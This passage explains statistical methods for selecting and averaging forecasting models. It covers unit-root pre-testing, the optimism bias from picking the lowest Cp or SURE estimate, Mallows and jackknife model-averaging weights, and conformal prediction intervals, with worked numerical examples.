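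This choice favors the unrestricted model. In a true random walk, the two extra coefficients lower the RSS by 7.3 − 1 = 6.3 times the noise variance on average, so the criterion usually rejects the unit root. Hansen finds that selecting by Mallows' criterion or AIC has very nearly the same risk as always using the unrestricted model, and sees little reason to select. BIC requires a reduction of 2 ln n, which grows without limit, so for any fixed c it imposes the unit root in nearly every long series.

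Many forecasters instead run a Dickey–Fuller test and impose a unit root unless the test rejects it. When the regression includes a trend, the test rejects at the 5% level if the t-statistic on the series' previous value is below −3.41. Pre-testing works well for a series extremely close to a random walk. Over most of the range Hansen examined, from c = −20 to 0, it had higher risk than always using the unrestricted model, often by a large margin.

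The test is designed to limit false rejections of a unit root. It has little power against a coefficient such as 0.90 with 100 observations, so it usually fails to reject the unit root at values of c where imposing it gives a higher forecast risk than estimating the coefficient. Hansen's simulations with 50 and 200 observations gave nearly the same pattern as the theory. The main exception was a model with eight extra lags and 50 observations, where estimation error made the unrestricted model worse than pre-testing at every c.

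Kejriwal and Yu estimated the trend by generalized least squares, which accounts for the persistence of the series. Far from the unit root, this lowers the unrestricted model's count from 3 to 2, because estimating the level of the series no longer adds to the risk. They also replaced the Dickey–Fuller test with a more powerful version based on the same idea, but pre-testing still had high risk at intermediate values of c. Both articles recommend averaging the restricted and unrestricted forecasts. In Hansen's calculations, such an average had lower risk than the unrestricted forecast at every c.

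Earlier studies, notably Stock (1996) and Diebold and Kilian (2000), judged pre-testing more favourably. Hansen replies that Stock's tables show the same high risk at intermediate values of c, and that Diebold and Kilian looked mainly at values very close to zero or very far from it, where the test works well. Those studies also concerned forecasts many periods ahead, where the choice matters more. With a coefficient of 0.95, a series is expected to lose 64% of its distance from trend within 20 periods, whereas a random walk is expected to lose none. Hansen's results cover only one-step forecasts, so the value of pre-testing at long horizons remains an open question.

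## The bias that comes from choosing the lowest estimate

Cp and SURE are unbiased for a model that the forecaster chooses in advance, but not for whichever model turns out to have the lowest estimate. Suppose two models both have a true prediction error of 100, and each model's estimate is independently 95 or 105 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 95 unless both are 105, so it averages 97.5. A forecaster who reports the lower estimate therefore understates the error by 2.5 on average, even though each model's estimate averages 100.

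These two models are equally good, so the forecaster loses nothing by choosing either one. How well the selected model forecasts is therefore a separate question from how accurate its reported error is.

The same bias appears wherever people pick the best of several noisy estimates. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) lists it alongside the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the value tends to win. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

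### Ten useless predictors

A forecaster has 100 observations with true means of zero and a noise variance of 1, and ten uncorrelated predictors that are pure noise. The forecaster fits a separate regression on each predictor, without an intercept, and keeps the regression with the lowest Cp.

Predictor j lowers the RSS by zⱼ², where zⱼ is its estimated coefficient divided by the standard error. Each zⱼ² has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so its expectation is 1. All ten models have one coefficient, so the lowest Cp belongs to the predictor with the largest zⱼ². The covariances between the observations and the selected fit also add up to the expectation of this largest value. The degrees of freedom of the search and the regression together are therefore

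df = ∫ [1 − F(x)¹⁰] dx = 3.80,

where the integral runs over all positive x and F(x) is the probability that a single zⱼ² is below x. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* credits Ye (1998) with the general rule, by which keeping the best k useless predictors uses the expected sum of the k largest values. The best two of ten use about 6.0 degrees of freedom. All ten use exactly 10, because there is nothing left to search. With 100 predictors to choose from, the best one uses 7.7.

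Cp counts only one degree of freedom. The expected RSS is 100 − 3.8 = 96.2, so the reported total error averages 98.2, but the selected model's expected total error on 100 new outcomes is 103.8. Forecasting zero every time would have an expected total error of 100. The forecaster therefore tends to report that the predictor helps when it makes the forecasts worse.

The size of the bias depends on how the forecaster searches:

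| How the forecaster uses the ten predictors | Degrees of freedom counted | True degrees of freedom | Reported error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One predictor, named in advance | 1 | 1 | 101.0 | 101.0 |
| Fixed order, Cp chooses how many | 0.79 | 2.23 | 99.3 | 102.2 |
| Best single predictor | 1 | 3.80 | 98.2 | 103.8 |
| Any combination, chosen by Cp | 1.57 | 5.72 | 97.4 | 105.7 |

In the second and fourth rows, the models Cp can select include one with no predictors. In the fourth row, each useless candidate adds 0.83σ² to the gap between reported and true error. According to Tibshirani and Rosset, Breiman warned of this bias in 1992 and estimated it at roughly 0.84σ² per predictor.

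The search also uses extra degrees of freedom when some predictors are useful. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* simulated 20 observations with ten correlated predictors, several of which had real effects. When best subset selection kept slightly fewer than three predictors on average, it used about nine degrees of freedom.

### Excess optimism

Tibshirani and Rosset call the gap between the last two columns of the table excess optimism:

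excess optimism = prediction error of the selected model − E[lowest SURE value].

Both terms are totals over the n observations. The optimism theorem applies to any procedure, including one that selects a model, so the gap equals 2σ² times the excess degrees of freedom. These are the true degrees of freedom of the whole procedure minus the average degrees of freedom used in SURE for the selected model. For the best single predictor, the gap is 2 × (3.80 − 1) = 5.6.

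Excess optimism also limits how much worse the selected model can be than the best candidate. The average of a minimum cannot exceed the minimum of the averages, so

E[lowest SURE value] ≤ prediction error of the best candidate.

The selected model's error is therefore at most the best candidate's error plus the excess optimism. Each of the ten single-predictor models has an error of 101 if the forecaster chooses it in advance. Choosing the model with the lowest estimate instead reduces the reported error by 2.8 and increases the true error by the same amount.

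Tibshirani and Rosset doubt that excess optimism can be negative for any reasonable family of methods, but they have no general proof. They do prove that it is never negative for simple shrinkage, regressions on subsets of predictors, and soft thresholding.

Shrinkage by a common factor is the easiest case. For a fixed factor c, SURE uses nc degrees of freedom. The factor that minimizes SURE, ĉ = 1 − nσ²/‖y‖², rises when any observation moves away from zero, which adds 2(1 − ĉ) to the divergence. The excess degrees of freedom therefore cannot exceed 2, and the excess optimism cannot exceed 4σ², however many quantities the forecaster shrinks.

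The forecaster can compute 2(1 − ĉ) from the data, which gives an exactly unbiased correction. For the ten stores in the shrinkage example, ĉ is 0.48 and the lowest SURE value for total risk is 4.8. The correction adds 2 × 2 × 0.52 = 2.1, raising the estimated risk to 6.9.

Tibshirani and Rosset consider nested regressions, in which each model contains all the predictors of the smaller ones. They show that if every predictor is useless, the excess is below 10 degrees of freedom for any number of predictors. This bound is loose, since the exact excess is 1.44 with ten uncorrelated predictors, as in the table, and approaches about 1.6 as their number grows. When choosing between two models that differ by one predictor, the excess is 0.415 if that predictor is useless. It peaks at 0.575 when the true coefficient is about 1.4 standard errors, and the selected model's estimate then understates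 the total error by 1.15σ².

The excess degrees of freedom from tuning the threshold in soft thresholding have no such constant limit. In simulations with n from 10 to 5,000 observations, they grew roughly in proportion to log n.

The excess also depends on the shape of the SURE curve. It tends to be small when the curve has a sharp minimum, because small changes in the data then hardly move the selected setting, and larger when the curve is flat. This fits Mallows' warning about models with nearly equal Cp. The formula behind these results assumes that the selected setting moves smoothly with the data. Tuned ridge regression may violate this assumption, because its SURE curve can have two minima and a small change in one observation can switch the choice between them.

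### A missing term

Tibshirani and Rosset also bounded the excess degrees of freedom for any collection of M regressions, nested or not. Their bound was 20 ln M plus 0.054 times the number of predictors in the largest model. Cauchois, Ali and Duchi (2021), in *A comment and erratum on “Excess Optimism”*, found that the derivation omits a term.

The omitted term is the covariance between the noise and Hμ, the selected model's fit to the true means, where H is the model's projection matrix and μ is the list of true means. If the model is fixed in advance, Hμ is constant, so this covariance is zero. Selection makes H depend on the noise, so the covariance can be nonzero.

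Suppose σ² is 1, two uncorrelated predictors each have a true coefficient of 10 standard errors, and the forecaster can keep only one. Cp selects the one with the larger estimate, which is the one with the larger error. The larger of two independent standard normal errors averages 0.56, so the omitted term is 10 × 0.56 = 5.6 degrees of freedom. The original formula gives an excess of zero. With coefficients of 30 standard errors, the excess would be 16.9, which is above the original bound of 13.9.

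In this example, selection does not make the forecasts worse. A model with either predictor alone has a total risk of 101, of which 100 comes from omitting the other predictor and 1 from estimating the coefficient. The selected model's risk is also 101, but its SURE averages 89.7, about 11% too low.

Cauchois and colleagues replace the faulty bound. Let r be the total risk of the best candidate divided by σ². If r is at least about ln M, the excess degrees of freedom are at most

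C √(r ln M),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the data or the models. They do not give its value. In the example, the square root is 8.4, so the bound has the right order of magnitude.

The new bound also covers linear smoothers such as ridge regression and, under some conditions, nearest-neighbour averages. The results for shrinkage do not use the faulty equation. The limit of 10 for useless nested predictors also still holds, because the omitted term is zero when all the true means are zero.

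### Selection can still be nearly optimal

Statisticians judge a selection rule against an oracle, an imaginary forecaster who knows which candidate has the lowest risk. An oracle inequality limits how much higher the risk of the selected model can be. Cauchois and colleagues derive one from their bound. Let R* be the oracle's total risk. If R* is at least about σ² ln M, then for every positive number η,

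risk of the selected model ≤ (1 + Cη)R* + Cσ² ln M/η.

A small η keeps the first term close to R* but enlarges the second. The best η makes the increase over R* proportional to √(R*σ² ln M). As a share of R*, the increase is √(σ² ln M/R*), apart from a constant factor. With R* = 100σ², this share is 15% for 10 candidates, 21% for 100 and 30% for 10,000, so it grows slowly with the number of candidates. If R* grows faster than ln M as the series gets longer, the ratio of the selected model's risk to the oracle's tends to one. Selection by Cp is then nearly optimal, as AIC is for long autoregressions.

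The guarantee is much weaker for a search over every combination of p predictors. There are 2ᵖ combinations, so ln M is about 0.69p, and selection can add risk of the same order as estimating all p coefficients does. In the example with ten useless predictors, the best candidate is the model without predictors, which has zero risk, so no percentage guarantee is possible.

The number of candidates matters less if they form an ordered family, such as ridge regressions with different penalties, where a larger penalty shrinks every component of the fit at least as much as a smaller one. In *The cost-free nature of optimally tuning Tikhonov regularizers and other ordered smoothers*, Bellec and Yang (2019) cite a 1994 result by Kneip that choosing from such a family by Cp raises the risk by at most a constant times σ√R* + σ². This bound does not depend on the number of candidates, so a forecaster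 can try 1,000 ridge penalties instead of 10 without weakening the guarantee, although trying 1,000 unrelated regressions would weaken it.

Bellec and Yang reduce the excess risk to a constant times σ² by averaging the fits instead of selecting one. They found no comparable guarantee for generalized cross-validation (GCV), and they cite settings where Cp is asymptotically optimal and GCV is not.

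These guarantees assume a known noise variance and cover methods that are linear in the data for a fixed setting. Bellec and Zhang knew of no general oracle inequality for using SURE to tune nonlinear methods such as the lasso, and they derived some such inequalities from their results on the variance of SURE.

*Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction* (2008) cites Kempthorne's 1984 proof that, for in-sample squared error, no selection rule can do at least as well as another for every true mean and better for some. A forecaster who replaces Cp with a different criterion therefore does better for some true means only by doing worse for others.

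### Correcting or avoiding the bias

When there is no formula for excess optimism, Tibshirani and Rosset estimate it with the parametric bootstrap. They simulate data sets from the selected model's fitted values and repeat the entire selection on each one. They then take the bootstrap estimate of the degrees of freedom and subtract the average number used in SURE for the selected models. The forecaster multiplies the difference by 2σ² and adds the result to the lowest SURE value from the original data.

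The forecaster needs to repeat the selection in each simulation, because refitting only the model selected on the original data leaves out the search. The same applies to a search for a break date.

They tested the method on shrinkage and soft thresholding, with 5,000 simulated data sets for each setting. The estimates of excess degrees of freedom were accurate when all the true means were zero. When some true means were not zero and n was large, the estimates were less accurate and tended to be too low. In one such setting, the bootstrap badly underestimated the total degrees of freedom, but its estimate of the excess was reasonable because much of the error cancelled in the subtraction.

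Simulating from the raw observations instead of the fitted values gave erratic results. Tibshirani and Rosset also describe a version that resamples the residuals, which does not require normal noise or a known variance. Forecasters are more likely to need this version, but Tibshirani and Rosset did not test it.

A forecaster can instead keep a final test period and use it only once, after selecting the model. The test error is free of selection bias, but it is very noisy if the period is short. With 12 test months and normal noise of variance 1, the average squared error has a standard deviation of about 0.41. Choosing the best of ten useless predictors from 100 observations understates the error by only 0.056 per observation, which is far too little to detect with 12 test months. The same search in a series of 20 observations would understate it by 0.28, but such a series has few observations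 to set aside for testing. A test period is therefore most useful after a very wide search in a long series.

If the forecaster tests several models on the final period and reports the lowest error, that error is again biased downward. Tibshirani and Rosset note that their inequality also applies to held-out data, because it requires only an unbiased error estimate for each candidate.

Accuracy on held-out data also doesn't show that a model is reliable for decisions under unfamiliar conditions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a linear model is accurate on held-out data but wrong where data are sparse. The treatment with the best predicted outcome lies in that sparse region, and its actual benefit is zero. A retailer who uses a demand model to find the most profitable price runs the same risk if that price is far from any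 it has charged before.

Limiting the candidates before looking at the outcomes reduces the understatement without setting aside data or running simulations. In the table, putting the ten predictors in a fixed order reduced it from 8.3 to 2.9, and naming a single predictor in advance eliminated it. But a short list may omit a useful predictor. A forecaster with good reasons for an order, such as recent lags before distant ones, loses little by using it.

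## Weighting forecasts with Mallows' criterion

A forecaster who selects the model with the lowest Cp gives that model all the weight, even if another model's Cp is only slightly higher. The forecaster can instead average the models' forecasts and use the covariance penalty to choose the weights, because the penalty applies to an average just as it does to a single model.

### The penalty for an average

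Suppose there are M least-squares models, and model m has kₘ coefficients, projection matrix Hₘ and weight wₘ. The average has the fitted values (Σ wₘHₘ)y. If the forecaster fixes the weights in advance, the matrix in brackets is fixed too, so the average is a linear smoother. The trace of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the traces, which gives

df = Σ wₘkₘ.

An equal mix of a regression with two coefficients and one with 12 therefore uses seven degrees of freedom.

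Hansen (2007), in *Least Squares Model Averaging*, put this count into Mallows' criterion:

C(w) = Σ (yₜ − μ̂ₜ(w))² + 2s² Σ wₘkₘ,

where μ̂ₜ(w) is the averaged fit and s² is the variance estimate from the largest model. Mallows model averaging uses the weights that minimise C(w), subject to two constraints: no weight is negative, and the weights sum to one. For weights fixed in advance, C(w) estimates the total error on n new outcomes, and for a stationary series it approximates n times the one-step MSFE. Peng (2026), in *Mallows-type model averaging*, credits Blaker with an earlier version for two nested models, published in 1999.

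To find the weights, let Rₗₘ be the sum over all periods of the residual of model l times the residual of model m. Then

C(w) = Σₗ Σₘ wₗwₘRₗₘ + 2s² Σ wₘkₘ.

Mallows' criterion is quadratic in the weights and the constraints are linear, so minimizing it is a quadratic program. Standard software solves it quickly even with many models, and the solution often gives many of them zero weight.

### Two models by hand

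With two nested models the forecaster can do without software. Let the larger model have q extra coefficients and weight w. Its residuals are uncorrelated in the sample with the difference between the two fits, so the average has a residual sum of squares of

RSS₂ + (1 − w)²(RSS₁ − RSS₂),

where RSS₂ belongs to the larger model. Write F = (RSS₁ − RSS₂)/s². (The textbook F-statistic also divides by q.) In units of s², the part of the criterion that depends on w is

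(1 − w)²F + 2qw,

which is lowest at w = 1 − q/F. If F is below q, this is negative and the constraint sets the weight to zero. For two extra coefficients, the weight on the larger model is therefore 1 − 2/F when F exceeds 2, and 0 otherwise.

If F = 5, the larger model gets a weight of 0.6. The expression above is 5 for the smaller model alone, 4 for the larger one alone and 3.2 for the average. Selection by Cp switches from the smaller to the larger model when F passes 4, while the averaging weight rises only from 0.49 to 0.51 as F goes from 3.9 to 4.1.

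The weight 1 − q/F is the SURE-tuned factor for shrinking many forecasts at once, applied here to the part of the fit that the extra predictors contribute. Averaging two nested models therefore shrinks the larger one towards the smaller. The table gives the expected addition to total risk for q = 2, in units of σ², if the noise is normal with known variance. The strength of the extra predictors is the total squared bias that omitting them would cause.

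| Strength of the two extra predictors | 0 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Larger model | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Selection by Cp | 0.81 | 2.73 | 2.54 |
| Mallows weights | 0.44 | 1.89 | 2.38 |

Averaging has lower risk than selection in all three columns, but when the extra predictors are strong, always using the larger model has even lower risk. With five or more extra coefficients, averaging has lower risk than the larger model however strong the extra predictors are.

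A forecaster who knew the strength of the extra predictors' effect could achieve a lower risk. Hansen shows that the best weight is strictly between 0 and 1 unless the extra predictors have no effect. At a strength of 3, the best weight is 0.6 and the risk is 1.2. Estimating the weight from the data raises the risk to 1.89.

The ban on negative weights matters because a predictor could otherwise get a large negative weight. With one extra predictor and F = 0.1, a common value for a useless predictor, the unconstrained weight would be 1 − 1/0.1 = −9. This unconstrained rule is Eldar's counterexample, for which SURE has no finite expectation. Hansen warns that dropping the constraint leads to "terrible empirical performance".

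### The courier company again

The courier company's four regressions have residual sums of squares of 110, 97, 92 and 88, with s² = 1. For a chain of nested models, the two-model formula gives the combined weight of all models from a given size upwards. Models with at least four coefficients together get 1 − 2/13 = 0.85, those with at least eight together get 1 − 4/5 = 0.20, and the largest gets 1 − 4/4 = 0. (If these figures did not fall as the models grew, the company would need the quadratic program.) Subtracting each figure from the one before gives the weights in the first row below.

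Smoothed AIC, a popular alternative, makes each model's weight proportional to e^(−AIC/2). Weighted BIC uses BIC instead and approximates Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its probability of being true.

| Coefficients, k | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows weights | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Smoothed AIC | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Weighted BIC | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
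| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The criterion is 104.5 for the Mallows weights, 105.0 for the model with four coefficients alone and 105.3 for equal weights. These differences are tiny for 100 weeks of data, and the lowest figure is too low because the company chose the weights that minimize it. In the two-model case, this search adds 2(1 − w) degrees of freedom whenever w is positive, as it does for a tuned shrinkage factor. For the company's weights it adds at least 1.9, which raises 104.5 to about 108.3. The 105.3 for equal weights needs no such correction, because the company could have chosen them before seeing the data.

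### Hansen's simulations

Hansen compared eleven ways of selecting or combining forecasts in two simulated designs, with 200 observations and 20,000 draws for each setting. In the first, the outcome depends on 12 predictors, and the candidate models use the first 0 to 12 of them. The predictors explain between 10% and 90% of the variance of the outcome, in eight patterns of coefficients. In the second, the series is a moving average of past shocks, and the candidates are autoregressions with 0 to 12 lags.

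He measured each method's risk as n(MSFE − σ²)/σ². A method's regret in a setting is its risk minus the lowest risk among the eleven methods in that setting, and its maximum regret is its largest regret across all settings of a design. Several of the methods use the models' past forecasts, each made with only the data available at the time.

| Method | Maximum regret, regression | Maximum regret, moving average |
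|---|---|---|
| Mallows weights | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Smoothed AIC | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Regression on past forecasts, constrained weights | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| AIC selection | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Selection by past forecast errors | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Weighted BIC | 14.8 | 2.7 |
| BIC selection | 20.1 | 4.1 |
| Regression on past forecasts, free weights | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| Weights inverse to past squared errors | 70.0 | 3.0 |
| Median forecast | 145.0 | 3.3 |
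| Simple mean | 146.0 | 100.0 |

With 200 observations, one unit of regret is 0.5% of the noise variance. The gap between Mallows weights and smoothed AIC in the first design is therefore 0.65% of the noise variance, which few forecasters would notice. The simple mean's regret of 146 is 73% of the noise variance.

Mallows weights were not the best in every setting. Weighted BIC and weights inverse to past squared errors each performed best in some settings but badly in others. The designs also suited the criterion, since the errors had constant variance, the series were stationary and the candidate models were nested.

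In his earlier simulations with independent observations, Hansen used samples of 50 to 1,000. In many cases Mallows weights had a lower risk than the best single model, which a forecaster could identify only by knowing the truth. Weighted BIC did better than Mallows weights in small samples when little of the outcome was predictable.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The simple mean came last in these simulations, but it has a strong record with real data. Hansen cites a series of studies by Stock and Watson in which it succeeded in economic forecasting. Economists call the difficulty of improving on the simple mean the forecast combination puzzle.

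Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, compared equal weights with estimated ones on two datasets. They forecast the equity premium, the return on shares above that on safe assets, by averaging 20 regressions with one predictor each, and equal weights were more accurate. When they averaged 63 models to predict 414 house prices in Taipei, the estimated weights did better because the larger models were more accurate and equal weights gave them too little influence.

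The main explanation is that estimating weights adds error, while the possible gain is often small. Suppose 20 forecasters predict the same series. Each forecaster's error is the sum of a shared, unforeseeable shock with variance 1 and an independent error with variance 1 for ten forecasters and 1.5 for the other ten. Equal weights have an MSFE of 1 + 25/400 = 1.0625, and the best possible weights have 1.0600. Estimating the 19 free weights by regression on N past periods adds roughly 19 × 1.06/N. With 100 periods this is 0.20, about 80 times the possible gain. It would take about 8,000 periods for the added error to fall to the size of the gain.

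The Mallows penalty does not protect against overfitting in the equity premium case. Each of the 20 regressions has two coefficients, a constant and a slope, so Σ wₘkₘ is 2 for any choice of weights. The penalty is therefore constant, and the chosen weights depend only on in-sample fit.

Equal weighting also shrinks the slopes heavily. If the 20 predictors are uncorrelated, averaging their regressions multiplies each slope by 1/20, which suits predictors as weak as those for share returns. With the ten useless predictors from the selection example, using the regression with the lowest Cp gives a total error of 103.8 on 100 new outcomes, and averaging all ten regressions equally gives 100.1.

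The same shrinkage is very harmful when a predictor is strong. In Hansen's first design, the third predictor appears in ten of the 13 models, so the simple mean removes 3/13 of its coefficient. If that predictor alone explained 90% of the variance, this shrinkage would raise the MSFE by 48% of the noise variance, or 96 on the regret scale. Hansen objects that equal weights make sense only if the set of models is reasonable, because one terrible model damages the average. A forecaster who uses equal weights still has to decide which models to include.

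Equal weights are therefore a good choice when there are many weak forecasts of similar quality and the record is short. Estimated weights are more useful when the models differ greatly in accuracy.

### How tightly to constrain the weights

A forecaster can constrain the weights without making them all equal. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, find a trade-off between bias and variance. Tighter constraints limit how much the estimated weights can vary, but they may exclude the weights that would remove the bias. Weights that sum to one keep the combination unbiased if every forecast is unbiased. Requiring non-negative weights tends to set many of them to exactly zero, which helps a forecaster who wants a short list of models.

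Their simulations used 10,000 observations and 42 predictors. In one setting, each model had its own block of independent predictors. The training error per observation under Mallows' criterion was as follows:

| Constraint | Training error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01 |
| Non-negative, at most one | 1.01 |
| Sum to one | 1.04 |
| Non-negative and sum to one | 6.10 |

Requiring the weights to be non-negative or to sum to one did little harm alone, but imposing both constraints made the forecasts far worse. If each model uses different information, the ideal forecast adds up their contributions, so every weight should be close to 1. Non-negative weights that sum to one cannot all be close to 1. Hansen's models are nested, so the largest one already includes all the information, and the constraints do much less harm.

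Looser constraints usually gave better forecasts in these simulations, except when the predictors had very heavy tails and the models shared some of them. Loose constraints did well partly because estimating a few weights from 10,000 observations adds almost no error. With 100 observations, tighter constraints could easily give better forecasts.

Zou and colleagues also suggest using the data to choose the constraint on the weights. The forecaster splits the sample into three parts, fits the models on the first, estimates the weights under each constraint on the second, and uses the third to find which constraint gives the narrowest prediction interval. A short series has few observations to split three ways.

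### Jackknife weights for unequal variances

Mallows' criterion assumes a common noise variance, and Hansen states that its weights are not optimal when the variance differs between observations. Suppose a forecaster averages a constant with the earlier five-period trend, and the noise variance is 4 in the first and last periods and 1 in the others. Adding the slope increases the weight of each observation in its own fitted value by 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The sum of the covariances rises by 4 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 3.4, but a forecaster who assumed the average variance in every period would use 2.2. If the slope lowers the RSS by 6.8, the trend should get a weight of 1 − 3.4/6.8 = 0.50, whereas the common-variance formula gives it 0.68.

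Jackknife model averaging, which Hansen and Racine introduced in 2012, avoids the problem by using leave-one-out predictions. It chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (yₜ − Σ wₘ μ̃ₜₘ)²,

where μ̃ₜₘ is the prediction of yₜ from model m fitted without period t. The criterion has no separate penalty and needs no variance estimate. It takes only one fit per model, and the weights again come from a quadratic program. According to Qu and colleagues, Hansen and Racine proved that these weights are asymptotically optimal for random samples even when the variances differ.

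The guarantee extends only partly to time series. Later work covers autoregressions with infinitely many lags, and regressions with correlated errors if the predictors in each period are unrelated to the errors in all periods. This condition excludes many predictive regressions, which forecast an outcome from variables known one period earlier. For instance, a fall in share prices lowers returns and raises the dividend yield, so a shock to this period's return also changes the predictor of the next period's return.

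Qu and colleagues imitated such data by simulating predictors with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.953 and a correlation of −0.71 between the two kinds of shock. The near-unit-root results show that the ordinary count of coefficients is unreliable when the autoregressive coefficient is that high and there are only 100 observations.

### What theory guarantees

Hansen proved in 2007 that Mallows weights are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in large samples they do about as well as the best weights in hindsight. The proof assumes that the observations are independent with equal variances, that the models are nested, and that every model omits something. It also restricts the weights to a grid, and a finer grid requires thinner tails in the noise. For weights in steps of one tenth, the 44th moment of the noise must be finite, which is true of normal noise but not of a Student's t distribution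 with five degrees of freedom.

In 2008 Hansen conjectured, but did not prove, that the result holds for dependent data. Qu and colleagues credit Liao and coauthors with proving it in 2021 for infinite-order autoregressions. Other work removed the grid and allowed models that are not nested. According to Peng's summary, the mildest condition in that work requires the square of the number of models, M², to be small relative to the total risk of the best average.

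None of these results says how well the weights perform in a sample of a given size. Peng supplies a bound for any n, which needs only a finite fourth moment. If σ² is known, then for any δ between 0 and 1,

total risk ≤ (1 + Cδ) × (lowest total risk of any average) + C(M/δ + M²).

The constant C is unspecified, so a forecaster cannot compute the bound, but it shows how adding models can increase forecast risk. One remedy is Peng's scheme, which adds predictors in blocks. If a forecaster can rank 1,000 predictors by importance, the first block contains the top seven, and each later block is about 14% larger than the one before. This leaves 23 nested models instead of 1,000, and under mild conditions the average of these 23 does almost as well as the best average of all 1,000.

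Peng, Li and Yang showed in 2025 that Mallows weights on nested models can match the best average over every subset of the predictors when the predictors' order of importance is largely known, but that no method can when the order is completely unknown. Peng has now bounded the loss in the unknown case. For p uncorrelated predictors and normal noise, the worst-case ratio of any method's risk to that of the best average is at least about 2 ln p when p is large, which gives 7.8 for 50 predictors.

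One method that reaches the limit gives each predictor its own weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies Mallows' penalty by 2 ln p. A predictor whose coefficient is t standard errors from zero gets the weight 1 − 2 ln p/t², or zero if that is negative. With 50 predictors and t = 4, the weight is 0.51, compared with 0.94 under the ordinary penalty. Soft and hard thresholding reach the same limit, so averaging has no worst-case advantage over a well-tuned selection method when the predictors come in no particular order.

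Even when the order is known, the guarantee can be slow to take effect. In Peng's simulations with heavy-tailed noise, the risk of the Mallows weights approached that of the best average as n rose from 100 to 12,800 when the coefficients declined slowly. When they declined fast, a substantial gap remained even at the largest sample size. In that case a few predictors provide nearly all the predictive power, so the risk of the best average is small and the risk added by estimating the weights is relatively large.

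### Prediction intervals for averaged forecasts

A weighted average gives a single number, and the usual formulas for its uncertainty assume that some model is correct and that the weights are fixed. Qu and colleagues avoid both assumptions with conformal inference, which judges a possible future value by how well it fits in with past errors:

1. Pick a candidate value for the next outcome and add it to the sample as if it had occurred.
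2. Estimate all the models and the weights again on the enlarged sample.
3. Compare the size of the candidate's residual with those of the past observations.
4. Keep the candidate unless its residual is among the largest, and repeat for other values.

With 99 past observations and 90% coverage, a candidate stays in the interval if at least ten past residuals are as large as its own. The weights are re-estimated for every candidate, so the interval accounts for the search for weights.

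If the order of the observations carries no information, the interval contains the outcome with at least the stated probability in a sample of any size. For a time series, the guarantee is only approximate, and the series must be long and stationary. In simulations with persistent predictors and 100 observations, coverage was close to the 90% target for all the weighting methods, including Mallows and jackknife weights.

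The time-series proof requires the weights to converge as the sample grows. Mallows weights converge at the usual 1/√n rate if a single mix of models is best. If several mixes tie for best, the weights can keep changing from sample to sample however long the series is, and Qu and colleagues do not resolve that case.
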